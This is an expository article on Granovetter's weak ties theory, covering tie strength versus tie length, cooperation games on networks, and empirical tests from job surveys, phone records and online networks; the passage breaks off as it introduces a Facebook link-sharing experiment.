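# Weak and Strong Ties in the Spread of Information and Cooperation

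## Ties, networks and cooperation games

Sociologists call a relationship between two people a tie, which is strong between close friends or relatives and weak between acquaintances. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Mark Granovetter (1973) argued that acquaintances bring people more new information than close friends do, because acquaintances link groups that would otherwise have no contact. The idea became one of the most influential in sociology, and researchers applied it to epidemics, new technologies and protest movements. Meanwhile, biologists and mathematicians were studying which patterns of ties help people cooperate when helping someone else means giving something up. The two lines of work sometimes disagree, partly because different things spread in different ways and partly because researchers often use "weak" for two separate properties of a tie.

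### A network of ten people

In a small example network, Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ella are all close friends with one another, and so are Farid, Grace, Hugo, Iris and Jonas. The only people who know each other across the two groups are Ella and Farid, who once took an evening class together and still exchange a few messages a year. A diagram of this network has ten dots for the people and 21 lines for the ties, with ten lines inside each group and one between them.

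A path is a chain of ties that leads from one person to another. Ana reaches Ben in one step and Jonas in three, through Ella and then Farid. The distance between two people is the number of steps in the shortest path between them.

The textbook chapter *Strong and Weak Ties* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) measures clustering as the share of pairs among a person's contacts who know each other. For example, Ana has four contacts, and all six pairs of them are friends, so her clustering is 1. Ella has five contacts, which make ten pairs. Four of those pairs include Farid, who knows none of her other contacts. The other six pairs are friends, so her clustering is 0.6.

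Removing the tie between Ella and Farid would split the network into two pieces. Such a tie, the only path between the two people at its ends, is a bridge. Strict bridges must be rare in any large population, because some roundabout path nearly always exists. Suppose an eleventh person, Kim, knows both Ben and Grace. Without the tie to Farid, Ella could still get a message to him in four steps, through Ben, Kim and Grace. Her tie to Farid is then only a local bridge, meaning that the two have no contact in common and would be more than two steps apart without it. Ana's tie to Ben is not a local bridge, because they have Carla, Dev and Ella as common contacts.

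A long tie is a slightly looser notion, a tie between two people who have few or no contacts in common. Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating and Modeling the Dynamics of Long Ties*, put a number on it, the tie's range, which is the length of the second shortest path between the two people. For Ana and Ben the range is 2. For Ella and Farid it is 4 if Kim exists and infinite if not. (Kim has now done her job, and the examples below leave her out.)

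### Strength is not length

The strength of a tie depends on the relationship between the two people it connects. Granovetter described it as a mixture of time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual help. A tie's length depends on its place in the network, so two people can tell a researcher how strong their tie is, but they can't say how long it is unless they know whom everybody else knows.

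Neither definition depends on the other. If Ella and Farid were brother and sister who talked every evening but kept their friends apart, their tie would be strong and still be a bridge. If Ben had joined his group a month ago and he and Carla had little to say to each other, their tie would be weak but still as short as a tie can be, because they share three friends.

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) point out that Granovetter used "strong" and "weak" to describe both a relationship and its effect on the network. A casual friendship is a weak relationship, but its effect on the network may be strong if it connects distant people. Centola and Macy call ties that connect distant people "long" to avoid this confusion. Granovetter argued that bridges are nearly always weak relationships, so in his theory the two properties occur together.

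In real data, weak ties and long ties coincide only partly. Lyu and colleagues followed calls and texts among phone users for two years. Contact was less frequent on ties of range 3 or 4 than on ties of range 2, which join people with a friend in common. It then rose again at longer ranges, and ties of range 6 or more carried about as much calling and texting as ties of range 2. People with few contacts were more likely to have long ties, but the pattern persisted when the researchers compared people with similar numbers of contacts. Among newly formed ties, however, people called each other less the longer the tie was. Calling is only one component of tie strength, but these results are enough to rule out treating "weak" as a synonym for "long". Whichever term a study uses, counts of phone calls measure a tie's strength and counts of mutual friends measure its length.

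### The donation game

To study cooperation, researchers need a precise version of the problem, and the simplest is the donation game. Each of two players either cooperates or defects. A cooperator pays a cost *c* so that the other player receives a larger benefit *b*; a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, Ella's payoffs in a game with Farid are:

| | Farid cooperates | Farid defects |
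|---|---|---|
| **Ella cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **Ella defects** | 3 | 0 |

If Farid cooperates, Ella gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Either way, she is better off by 1 if she defects, because she avoids the cost of cooperating. Farid faces the same payoffs. Two players who each maximize their own payoff will therefore both defect and get 0, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This makes the donation game a form of the prisoner's dilemma. Most of the results depend on the size of the benefit relative to the cost, so researchers report them in terms of the ratio *b*/*c*, which is 3 here.

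The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each member chooses whether to pay *c* into a common pot, the pot grows by a factor of *r*, and all members get equal shares whether or not they paid. If *r* is more than 1 but less than the number of members, the group gains when everyone pays, but each member gets back less than *c* from his or her own payment.

### Putting a game on a network

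In the usual set-up, each person plays the donation game with every contact and treats them all alike, so Ella cannot cooperate with her friends and defect against Farid. This is a large simplification to keep in mind when applying the models to real people.

Suppose that all five in Ella's group cooperate, all five in Farid's group defect, and all ties count equally. Ana plays four games against cooperators and collects 4 × 2 = 8. Ella also gets 8 from her friends but loses 1 to Farid, for a total of 7. Farid gets 3 from Ella and nothing from anybody else. His four friends get 0. The cooperators do much better than the defectors only because they mostly meet one another. The dilemma remains, though, because Ella would collect 12 if she alone switched to defection.

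These payoffs are sums, as in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006). *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) instead uses averages over a person's contacts, which gives Ana 2, Ella 1.4 and Farid 0.6. The choice hardly matters where everyone has the same number of contacts, but it can matter a lot where people differ. Take a cooperator with twenty contacts, ten of them cooperators, and another with two contacts, both cooperators. The first has the higher total (10 against 4) and the second has the higher average (2 against 0.5), so the method decides which of them looks more successful. The extreme case is a star, in which one central person knows everyone and the others know only that person. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogeneous Structures* (2013) compares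 the two methods on a star with *N* outer people. Under averaging, an outer person who cooperates still bears the full cost *c* but adds only *b*/*N* to the central person's payoff, and cooperation does much worse.

Models represent tie strength as a number called the tie weight. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) interpret it as the share of a person's time spent with each contact. If Ella spent 60 percent of her social time with Ana and 10 percent with each of the other four, her game with Ana would have 60 percent of the weight in her average payoff. Of Granovetter's four ingredients of tie strength, this kind of model includes only time, so it captures intimacy only as far as intimacy affects the time people spend together.

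*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the public goods game in which each person hosts a game for themselves and all their direct contacts. Ella therefore plays in six games: her own, one for each of her four friends, and Farid's. In Farid's game she shares a pot with Grace, whom she has never met, so the public goods game links people up to two steps apart in the network, whereas the donation game links only direct contacts.

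### How behaviour spreads by copying

For payoffs to change behaviour, a model also needs an update rule, which sets who copies whose behaviour and when. The most common rule in this literature is death-birth updating. In the biological process it is named after, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with their offspring, with fitter neighbours more likely to succeed. Allen and Lippner's group also give the rule a social interpretation, in which a random person decides to reconsider, drops their old behaviour, and copies one of their contacts. The person is more likely to copy contacts with higher payoffs and contacts with heavier ties.

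Most of the mathematics assumes that payoffs change these odds only slightly, on the grounds that one game is a small part of anybody's life. This condition is called weak selection. For example, suppose each person's score is 1 plus a tenth of their average payoff, and the chance of being copied is proportional to the score. If Ella reconsiders, she compares four friends who score 1.2 each with Farid, who scores 1.06, and she copies Farid's defection with a probability of about 18 percent. If Farid reconsiders, he compares Ella, who scores 1.14, with four defectors who score 1 each, and he copies her cooperation with a probability of about 22 percent. Cooperation is therefore a little more likely than defection to cross the bridge. If payoffs had no effect, both probabilities would be 20 percent.

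That is only one step from a favourable starting point, so it does not show that cooperation will take over. The standard, harsher test starts with a single cooperator in a random place among defectors. Copying continues until everyone behaves alike, and the test measures how often everyone ends up cooperating. If payoffs had no influence, this would happen with probability 1/*N* in a population of *N*. The critical ratio is the value of *b*/*c* above which the network and the update rule together raise the probability above 1/*N*.

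Allen and Lippner's group found a formula that gives the exact critical ratio for any network under weak selection. For the ten people here, with equal weights and averaged payoffs, the critical ratio is about 25, so selection works against cooperation at a ratio of 3. This is because cooperators start at a disadvantage. If Ana is the only cooperator, her average payoff is −1, while Ben, Carla and Dev each average 0.75 at her expense. Cooperation has to get through this stage mostly by luck before cooperators can form a cluster and benefit from one another.

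The critical ratio depends heavily on the update rule. On a large ring, where everyone has two contacts, Ohtsuki and colleagues found a critical ratio of 2 under death-birth updating. It rises to 4 if the person who reconsiders may also keep the old behaviour. Under birth-death updating, where a successful person is picked first and their behaviour then replaces a random contact's, no ratio is high enough. The results differ because the rules put different people in competition. Under death-birth updating, the rivals are two contacts of the same third person, and on a ring they do not play each other. Under birth-death updating, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster competes with the defector next door, whom it also helps. We cannot tell from the mathematics which rule is closest to the way people change their habits.

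### Four things that can spread

A result about one kind of spread need not hold for another, and the tie between Ella and Farid shows why.

Say Ella hears that the library is closing early. Telling Farid takes a few seconds, she still knows it afterwards, and he needs to hear it only once. After one more round of messages, his whole group knows.

Social influence affects whether people join a strike or buy an unproven machine, and Farid may want to see more than one person do so before he does. The number of people he needs to see is his adoption threshold. If everyone's threshold is two, neither behaviour spreads from Ella's group to his, because nobody in his group has more than one contact in hers.

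Cooperation can spread from Ella to Farid through her example alone, as it did above. But cooperating then lowers Farid's payoff in every game he plays, including four with defectors, and he may well return to defecting the next time he reconsiders. By contrast, people do not usually forget a fact because it no longer benefits them.

Scarce resources work differently again. If Ella lends Farid her savings, she cannot also lend them to Ana, so she has to choose whom to put first, and a strong tie may matter more than a long one. Job tips are harder to classify. A tip is information and takes almost no effort to repeat, but Easley and Kleinberg treat news of good jobs as scarce, and if Ella wants the vacancy herself, everyone she tells is a possible competitor. Granovetter's best-known evidence came from people who had recently changed jobs.

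## Granovetter's argument that new information comes through acquaintances

Granovetter interviewed people in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs, and he often asked whether a friend had told them about the new job. Many corrected him, saying, "Not a friend, an acquaintance." Close friends care more about us and have more reason to help, but Granovetter explained why acquaintances came up so often by considering whom our close friends know.

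### Close friends share friends

Granovetter left it to later researchers to measure the four components of tie strength (time, emotional intensity, intimacy and mutual help) and to decide how much each should count. He sorted ties roughly into strong, weak and absent. He classed a tie to someone we merely nod to in the street as absent rather than weak.

His central hypothesis is that the stronger the tie between two people, the larger the share of their combined contacts who have ties to both. Their combined contacts are everyone else with a tie to at least one of them. In the ten-person network, Ana and Ben's combined contacts are Carla, Dev and Ella, who all know both of them. Ella and Farid have eight combined contacts, none of whom knows both.

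Granovetter gave three reasons to expect a person's close friends to know each other. The first is the amount of time close friends spend together. If Ella spends 60 percent of her time with Ana and 40 percent with Ben, and the two arrangements are independent, all three will be together 24 percent of the time, and Ana and Ben will soon get to know each other. If she spends 5 percent of her time with each, all three will be together only 0.25 percent of the time. Second, close friends tend to be alike, so if Ana and Ben both resemble Ella, they probably resemble each other and will get on when they meet. Third, psychologists' work on cognitive balance suggests that people want their feelings to agree with those of their good friends. Ana would find it a strain to dislike someone Ella is fond of, whereas few people mind what an acquaintance thinks of another acquaintance.

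### Why a bridge has to be weak

Suppose Ella is close to both Ana and Ben, but Ana and Ben have no tie. Granovetter's hypothesis implies that this is the least likely arrangement of three people. He called it the forbidden triad and, to simplify his argument, assumed that it never occurs. Under this assumption, Ana and Ben must have a tie, though it can be weak.

Suppose the tie between Ella and Farid is strong. If Ella also has a strong tie to Ana, the rule requires some tie between Ana and Farid. A message can then go from Ella to Ana to Farid, so the direct tie is not the only path and therefore not a bridge. The same reasoning applies if Farid is the one with another strong tie. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has any other strong tie, which is unlikely outside a very small group. Apart from that exception, all bridges are weak.

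Ella and Farid, the close brother and sister imagined earlier who kept their friends apart, would break the rule eight times. To satisfy it, each would have to know all four of the other's friends.

The proof covers local bridges too, because the detour through Ana has only two steps and a local bridge has no detour that short. Granovetter called the length of the shortest detour the degree of a local bridge, which is the same as the range that Lyu and colleagues measured in phone records. A local bridge with a higher degree is more important, just as a road bridge is more important when the next crossing is fifty miles away instead of one. A very long detour may be useless in practice, because messages get garbled or people stop passing them on.

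The ten people form 45 pairs, and a message can travel between any two of them. Removing the tie between Ella and Farid separates the two groups, which cuts off 25 of the 45 pairs. Removing the friendship between Ana and Ben cuts off nobody, because they can still talk through Carla. Removing the friendship between Ana and Ella also cuts off nobody, but it adds a step to six of Ana's paths.

Granovetter argued that losing an average weak tie hinders the spread of information more than losing an average strong one. He used a rumour as an example. Suppose Ana tells a rumour to four close friends, and each of them tells the other three. Those twelve further conversations reach nobody new. If Ella, one of the four, also tells her acquaintance Farid, that single conversation reaches a new person, and his next four conversations reach four more. Granovetter assumed that people become a little less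 keen to repeat a rumour with each round. Among close friends, the early, enthusiastic rounds go largely to people who have already heard it, so the rumour may die out within a few cliques. Without this loss of interest, nearly everyone would eventually hear the rumour, and weak ties would only make it spread faster.

### The evidence in the 1973 paper

Granovetter had to rely mostly on studies designed for other purposes. A 1962 review covered 506 studies of how innovations and ideas spread, but many of the researchers had never asked who knew whom. Those who did ask usually let each person name only a few others, which left out most acquaintances.

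Rapoport and Horvath asked 851 pupils at a Michigan junior high school to list their eight best friends in order. They took random groups of nine pupils, looked up each pupil's first and second choices, then the first and second choices of those pupils, and continued until no new names appeared. They repeated this with second and third choices, and so on down to seventh and eighth. First and second choices led to the fewest pupils, and seventh and eighth choices led to the most. This fits the claim that the social circles of the closest friends overlap the most. However, even an eighth-best friend is a friend rather than an acquaintance, and the study counted the people a message could have reached without tracking an actual message.

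Korte and Milgram tracked booklets that people forwarded to a stranger through chains of personal contacts. In one study the senders were white and the target was black, so at some point in each chain a white person first sent the booklet to a black person. Granovetter compared these handoffs using unpublished data from Korte. When the white sender described the black recipient as an acquaintance, 50 percent of the chains eventually reached the target, compared with 26 percent when the sender described the recipient as a friend. Granovetter did not report how many chains each percentage was based on. The senders also chose their own recipients, and those who chose an acquaintance may have done so because that person was well placed to reach the target.

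In his own survey of professional, technical and managerial workers, Granovetter asked 54 people who had found their jobs through a contact how often they had been seeing that contact at the time.

| Frequency of contact | Share of job changers |
|---|---|
| Often (at least twice a week) | 16.7% |
| Occasionally (more than once a year but less than twice a week) | 55.6% |
| Rarely (once a year or less) | 27.8% |

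The three groups had 9, 30 and 15 people. Many of the contacts were former colleagues or old college friends, and some had been almost forgotten until the job changer met them by chance. Granovetter concluded that a contact's position in the network matters more than how much the contact wants to help. The table supports this less clearly than it first appears to, because the middle group is broad enough to include both a friend seen every Saturday and a former boss seen twice a year.

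Of the people Granovetter surveyed, 39.1 percent had heard about the job directly from the employer, whom they already knew, and another 45.3 percent had heard through one intermediary. He had expected job news to travel along long chains, as rumours do. Contacts close to the employer can also recommend an applicant, so the survey cannot separate the value of the news from the value of a recommendation.

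In a simpler objection, which Granovetter printed in a footnote, Donald Light argued that most of anyone's ties are weak, so most job news would come through weak ties even if strength made no difference. Granovetter replied that nobody had good data on how many acquaintances people have, and that close friends' greater willingness to help might be expected to make up for their small numbers. If news flowed in proportion to the time people spend together, far more of it would come through strong ties than a count of ties suggests.

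The reply shows that Light's baseline is not the only reasonable one, but it does not answer the objection. Suppose a typical job changer had 10 contacts seen often and 90 others. The 10 would provide a sixth of the jobs, so each would be about 1.8 times as likely to provide a job as each of the others. Acquaintances would then provide most of the jobs, even though each was individually less likely to help. A survey of successful job changers cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out all the contacts who provided nothing. Experimenters on the networking site LinkedIn later avoided this problem by varying which new ties people formed.

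### Weak ties that are not bridges

Even if every bridge is a weak tie, most weak ties may not be bridges, as the earlier case of Ben the newcomer and Carla showed. If a town had a thousand weak ties and only ten bridges, and every bridge was a weak tie, 99 percent of its weak ties would not be bridges.

In *Logical Weakness of "The Strength of Weak Ties"*, Takahashi and Inamizu (2014) argue that Granovetter first claims that bridges are weak ties and then, when he turns to the evidence, wrongly treats weak ties as bridges. They also object that he offers very little evidence that forbidden triads never happen.

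On the first charge, Granovetter had written that weak ties are "certainly not automatically bridges", and Neal (2024), in *The not-so-forbidden triad*, lists Takahashi and Inamizu among several researchers who have misread him. But the critics have a point about the evidence, because the job survey measured how often people met, not whether their ties were bridges. It supports the theory only if a good share of those weak ties did lead to separate groups. In a 1983 review of the research, Granovetter stated explicitly that only weak ties that act as bridges have the special value he described, and most weak ties may not be bridges.

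The second charge is weaker, because Granovetter acknowledged that he was exaggerating. He expected his conclusions to hold to the degree that the triad is rare. As evidence that it is rare, he cited an analysis of 651 sociograms, which record whom the members of a group choose as friends. In 90 percent of them, two mutual choices with the third tie missing occurred less often than expected by chance. That makes the triad uncommon enough to support a tendency, but it falls well short of what the proof requires.

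Neal measured how closely real networks fit the assumptions, using 56 data sets from schools, workplaces, criminal groups and online communication. Tie strength and shared contacts had an average correlation of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neal then counted the strongest fifth of ties as strong, the weakest fifth as weak, and the fifth with the least overlap in contacts as bridges. On average, 9 percent of strong ties were bridges and 51 percent of bridges were weak. Both figures would be about 20 percent if strength and bridging were unrelated, so Granovetter was right about the direction of the relationship, but he reasoned as if no strong ties were bridges and all bridges were weak.

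Neal tested whether the difference matters by simulating news spreading among 100 people. Weak bridges gave people the best access to new information when the network met all of Granovetter's assumptions, but strong bridges were better when the network violated those assumptions about as much as real networks do. The simulation favours strong bridges because it assumes people are more likely to pass news along a strong tie, which is reasonable for close friends. The result suggests that the ideal source of news is a good friend in another group, though such friends are hard to find.

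Granovetter's focus on weak ties, rather than on the bridges that carry new information, goes back to an August 1969 draft titled "Alienation Reconsidered". INSNA, an association of network researchers, printed the draft in its newsletter *Connections* in 1982. It set out to refute the view that modern life, with its many superficial acquaintances, leaves people isolated and society fragmented. Neal, who asked Granovetter about it, reports that journal reviewers disliked this framing and rejected the paper, and that the later version dropped the framing but kept the focus on weak ties. This focus also had a practical advantage, because in 1973 a researcher could easily ask people how often they saw someone, but finding the bridges in a large network was very hard.

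### Two early tests

Friedkin (1980) ran the most direct early test, reported in *A test of structural features of Granovetter's strength of weak ties theory*. Friedkin sent questionnaires to the 136 faculty members of seven biological science departments at one university, and 97 replied. Friedkin counted a tie as strong if both scientists reported talking with the other about the other's current research, and weak if only one did. By this measure, 69 percent of the 712 ties were weak.

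All eleven local bridges in the network were weak ties. If bridges had been no more likely than other ties to be weak, the chance of this would have been less than 2 percent. As predicted, scientists with stronger ties also shared more contacts. In one typical comparison, pairs with no tie shared 6 percent of their combined contacts, pairs with a weak tie shared 23 percent, and pairs with a strong tie shared 33 percent.

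Friedkin also tested the removal of local bridges, which Granovetter had only imagined. Without the eleven local bridges, 115 fewer pairs of scientists were exactly two steps apart. Removing eleven other weak ties reduced the number of such pairs by 17 on average, and removing eleven strong ties reduced it by 5. The network as a whole changed little, however, and 99 percent of pairs were still within three steps of each other. A dense network of colleagues nearly always has another path between two people, so the large loss of 25 pairs in the ten-person example depends on the connections between groups being very sparse.

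Friedkin warned against reading too much into this argument about the shape of the network. A local bridge may carry valuable news, but it may not do so regularly. The two people it connects have no contacts in common, so if one forgets to mention something, no mutual contact can pass it on. Granovetter himself assumed that information is more likely to pass between two people when more paths connect them, which implies that a lone bridge is a poor channel.

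Weimann studied how information and influence moved through ties in an Israeli kibbutz with 280 members, and Granovetter described the findings in the 1983 review. Strong ties tended to form closed triangles and weak ties did not, as the theory requires. Weak ties carried news between groups, but information moved faster through strong ties, people found it more credible, and most of the influence on decisions also came through strong ties. Weimann concluded that acquaintances bring new ideas into a group and close friends then determine whether anyone acts on them.

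Granovetter called the early test results "very encouraging, but not conclusive". He had found many of the studies because their authors knew or cited him, and he pointed out that researchers who tried his argument and found it useless would probably not have mentioned it.

### The West End and Charlestown

The last part of the 1973 paper moves from news to joint action. In the 1950s the city of Boston planned to demolish the West End, a working-class neighbourhood with a large Italian community. The residents never managed to organise against the plan, and the city tore the neighbourhood down. Yet the sociologist Herbert Gans, who lived there at the time, described a place full of close-knit groups. A few years later Charlestown, another working-class Boston neighbourhood, organised and defeated a similar plan.

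Granovetter suggested that the close-knit groups were part of the problem. In a neighbourhood where people have ties to everyone in their own clique and to nobody outside it, leaflets can tell every household about a protest. But he cited research showing that people rarely act on such information unless they also hear it from someone they know, so enthusiasm would have to start afresh in every clique. Trust in leaders would also be harder to build, because people are more willing to follow a leader if someone they know can vouch for that person and, if necessary, intercede on their behalf. Leaders also have little reason to respond to people they have no direct or indirect connection to.

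Granovetter admitted that West Enders surely had some acquaintances in the neighbourhood. But they belonged to few formal organisations and mostly worked elsewhere, so they would have met new people mainly through existing friends. Someone we meet through a friend already shares that friend with us, so the new tie cannot be a bridge. Charlestown had many organisations, and most of its men worked locally, which gave people several separate ways to meet. Granovetter proposed as a rough rule that the more local bridges a community has, and the higher their degree, the better it can act together.

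Granovetter's claim about organising against a demolition plan differs from his claim about rumours and jobs. People who fight a demolition plan give up evenings and effort, but if they succeed, everyone keeps their home, including those who didn't help. This makes the fight much like a public goods game. Granovetter wrote about trust and recruitment but did not consider the temptation to let others do the work.

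Gans rejected the explanation in a 1974 exchange with Granovetter, which *Weak Ties* (Kurgan, Brawley and colleagues, 2020) recounts. He said that when the West End faced demolition, nobody in Boston had yet defeated such a plan, and major institutions in the neighbourhood supported it. Charlestown's residents faced their plan in 1963, with the West End as a warning. Gans also said that residents had hardly thought of the West End as one neighbourhood until the city decided to demolish it. Granovetter answered that the West End's networks would probably have prevented resistance even with a successful example to follow. But Gans's book mentions a few people who carried news between the groups. If they did, the West End had at least some bridges, and information alone was not enough to get people to act together.

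Granovetter had no network data for either neighbourhood and acknowledged that without it "all this is speculation". The nearest thing to a test in his 1983 review is Steinberg's study of five protest groups that formed over school issues in one suburb. Four of the groups recruited their first members mainly through weak ties, and three of those achieved many of their aims. The fifth recruited close friends, who mostly belonged to the same few organisations, and failed. Only one group recruited this way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

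## Tests of whether weak ties carry new information

Granovetter's argument rests on three claims: weak ties link groups that would otherwise have no contact, the information that passes through them is new, and that information is useful. Each claim can hold without the others, so researchers can test them separately. A person might know people in ten distant groups but hear almost nothing from them, or might hear plenty of news that is of no use. Most early tests relied on people's memories of whom they knew and how often they met. Phone companies, employers and social networking sites later gave researchers records of millions of ties, and a few of the sites also ran experiments.

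### Weak ties as links between groups

*Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks* (Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues, 2007) analyzes 18 weeks of mobile phone records covering about a fifth of one country's population. It counts two people as tied only if each had called the other, and measures the strength of their tie by the total time they spent talking. The resulting network has 4.6 million people and 7 million ties.

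For each tie, the researchers calculated the overlap, which is Granovetter's measure of the share of two people's combined contacts who know them both. As he had predicted, average overlap rose with tie strength, and it did so across about 95 percent of the ties. When the researchers randomly shuffled the call times among the same ties, overlap was no longer related to strength.

Onnela and colleagues found that people talk longest on the phone within their own circle. They could easily have found that people talk longest on the ties between groups, since in many transport networks the heaviest traffic runs along the routes that connect distant regions.

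Other data show a relationship in the same direction. *The Social Bow Tie* (2017) compares villagers in India with mobile phone users in a European country. In both places, two people had stronger ties when they shared more friends, but weaker ties when each also had a tightly knit circle of their own. The size of the relationship varies widely between settings. Neal found an average correlation of 0.31 across 56 networks, with a range from about zero in one workplace to 0.84 in a school.

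Onnela and colleagues then deleted ties from their network, starting with the weakest. The network held together at first, then fell apart suddenly once about 80 percent of the ties were gone. When they started with the strongest ties instead, the network shrank gradually and never collapsed. Granovetter expected this pattern, but by the time the network fell apart, the deleted "weak" ties included all but the fifth with the most talking time. When the researchers deleted ties in order of overlap, starting with the lowest, the network fell apart sooner, at about 62 percent. The number of contacts two people share is therefore a better predictor of whether their tie holds the network together than the time they spend talking.

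The average person in this network had only about three ties, so the network leaves out most of each person's acquaintances. If Ella and Farid had a mutual friend outside the recorded fifth of the population, their tie would look like a bridge even though it was not one.

*On Facebook, most ties are weak* (2012) describes a similar deletion test, in which simulated news spread between Facebook friends. Deleting weak ties reduced the spread more than deleting strong ones did. But the researchers defined a weak tie as one between two communities, so they showed that bridges matter, but not that casual relationships do.

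### How news gets stuck

A tie between two groups carries little information if the people it connects rarely talk. Onnela and colleagues tested how much this matters by simulating the spread of a piece of news from one random person. They made the chance of passing it on proportional to the time two people spent on the phone, then repeated the simulation with every tie set to the same average strength. News spread much more slowly with the real call times. The number of informed people jumped when the news reached a new group, then stayed flat until somebody passed it to the next group.

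Suppose that each week Ella has a 50 percent chance of passing some news to each of her close friends and a 2 percent chance of passing it to Farid. Nearly all her close friends will know within a month, but Farid and everybody in his group will wait 50 weeks on average.

Most people in the simulation first heard the news through a tie of intermediate strength, with a total of about 100 seconds of calls over 18 weeks. People with weaker ties talked too little to pass much on, and stronger ties were mostly within one community. Onnela and colleagues concluded that weak and strong ties are both poor channels for information. But "intermediate" is relative to the other ties in the phone records. Two people who talk for less than two minutes in four months would normally count as acquaintances, unless they mostly meet in person.

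The simulation also assumes that people pass on news only in conversations they would have had anyway. But someone looking for a job or a flat can ring an acquaintance after a year of silence, and Onnela and colleagues themselves suggest active searching as a way around the problem.

### Ties that are both long and strong

In *Network Wormholes*, Park, Blumenstock and Macy (2018) examined 11 networks on four continents, with 56 million Twitter users and 58 million mobile phone subscribers. On Twitter, they counted two people as tied if they had mentioned each other, and measured the tie's strength by the number of mentions. The ties that spanned the greatest distances were nearly as strong as those within a small circle of friends. This fits the phone records of Lyu and colleagues, in which contact was lowest on ties of range 3 or 4 and higher on much longer ones.

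The two groups averaged over different ties, which may explain why these findings appear to contradict those of Onnela and colleagues. The phone study grouped ties by overlap, which is zero for every tie of range 3 or more, so it put slightly long and extremely long ties together. If most of these ties have a range of 3 or 4, a few longer and stronger ones will hardly change the average strength.

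Very long ties may be strong partly because the weaker ones don't last. People with mutual friends keep running into each other without making an effort, but people with no friends in common have to want to stay in touch. The long ties that last are therefore likely to be the ones both people value. *Social bridges are more stable than you thought* reports that long ties tend to persist and may even get stronger, and attributes this to the benefits of the exchange.

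These findings weaken but do not overturn the first of Granovetter's three claims. In a large network, weak ties are generally more likely than strong ones to lead out of the group, but some of the ties that reach furthest across the network are friendships.

In *The key to the weak-ties phenomenon*, Shang, Small and colleagues (2019) dispute the explanation more directly. They argue that weak ties matter because the people connected by them often have many mutual friends, which is nearly the opposite of Granovetter's reason. They used wall posts among 63,891 Facebook users, e-mails among 986 people at a European research institution, and face-to-face contacts among 327 high-school students. They split each record into an earlier and a later half and tried to use the earlier half to predict which pairs would be in contact in the later half.

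The researchers' basic formula multiplies the number of mutual contacts by the strength of the tie raised to a power, α. With α = 1, a pair with three mutual contacts and four past messages scores 12. With α = −1, the same pair scores 0.75, while a pair with three mutual contacts and only one message scores 3, so negative values of α favour weak ties. When α was negative, the predictions were best if the researchers gave mutual contacts extra weight and worst if they ignored them. When α was positive, the weight given to mutual contacts made little difference.

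The result shows that mutual friends help predict which weak ties will stay active. But Shang and colleagues measured future contact, not the flow of information. An acquaintance who shares ten friends with Ella will probably meet her again through them, but that is no reason to expect the acquaintance to bring news that the ten friends don't have.

### New items per message and per week

Suppose Ana sends Ella ten messages a week, and 20 percent of them contain something new to Ella. Farid sends her one message a week, with an 80 percent chance of being new. Farid's message is four times as likely to be new as each of Ana's, but Ana delivers two new items a week on average, compared with Farid's 0.8. Ana remains the better source of new information as long as more than 8 percent of her messages are new.

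In *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) argue that a person with a more diverse network, one whose contacts belong to separate groups, will usually have less "bandwidth" (amount of communication) with each contact. People who share friends see more of each other and have more reason to help each other, so they talk more.

Which kind of tie brings more news depends partly on whether relationships or time is scarce. If Ella has room for only one more relationship, another friend like Ana will bring her more news than another acquaintance like Farid. If she has time for only ten more messages a week, another friend like Ana will bring two new items, while ten more acquaintances like Farid could bring eight, provided they don't repeat one another.

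Contacts often repeat one another, and Aral and Van Alstyne worked through an example of how much this matters. Alex has two contacts, Isaac and Jake, who are strangers to each other. Each knows four things the other doesn't and sends Alex two messages, so Alex learns four things. Beth has two close friends, Kim and Lauren, who know each other and know the same four things. Each sends Beth three messages. Kim's messages cover three of the four things, and there is a three in four chance that Lauren's include the fourth. Beth therefore learns 3.75 things on average, slightly fewer than Alex, even though she receives two more messages.

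Small changes in the assumptions put Beth ahead.

| What changes | New items for Alex | New items for Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 3.75 |
| Alex gets one message from each contact, Beth gets four | 2 | 4 |
| Half of what Jake knows, Isaac also knows | 3 | 3.75 |
| Each contact knows 12 things instead of four | 4 | 5.25 |
| Everyone's information changes before Beth talks to Lauren | 4 | 6 |

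The last row matters most for news that goes out of date. A roof needs repair roughly once in 20 years, so a roofer loses little by hearing about possible work from people he rarely sees. But a trader gains nothing from hearing about a price difference a week late. Even if Beth's friends all know the same things, they can keep telling her something new as long as what they know keeps changing.

Some information is also hard to pass on in a short exchange. A colleague whom Ella hardly knows can tell her that a useful piece of software exists, but getting it to work may take several hours of help, which she is more likely to get from a friend. Friends also know what interests her, so they can volunteer relevant news.

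To test the theory, Aral and Van Alstyne analysed the content of e-mails at an executive recruiting firm with 14 offices in the United States, where 87 percent of eligible employees agreed to take part. Recruiters match candidates to employers and depend on hearing about both. With the text, the researchers could measure how much of the information was new, which earlier researchers had usually inferred from the shape of the network. They found that bridging ties could offer less new information than ties within a close group, for the reasons in the table. A later paper, *What (Exactly) Is Novelty in Networks?*, analyses a corporate e-mail network over time. It distinguishes diverse, non-redundant and unique information, and again finds the trade-off between diversity and bandwidth.

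Both analyses concern e-mail at work, where people have professional reasons to keep each other informed. They show that a bridge is not always the best source of news, but not that close friends are usually better sources outside an office.

### An experiment with web links

Even with the text of every message, it is hard to tell whether a person learned something from a friend or would have found it anyway, because close friends read the same newspapers and visit the same websites. Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, dealt with this by randomly leaving some of the web links shared by friends out of Facebook users' news feeds. The experiment ran for seven weeks in 2010 and included 253 million users and about 76 million links.

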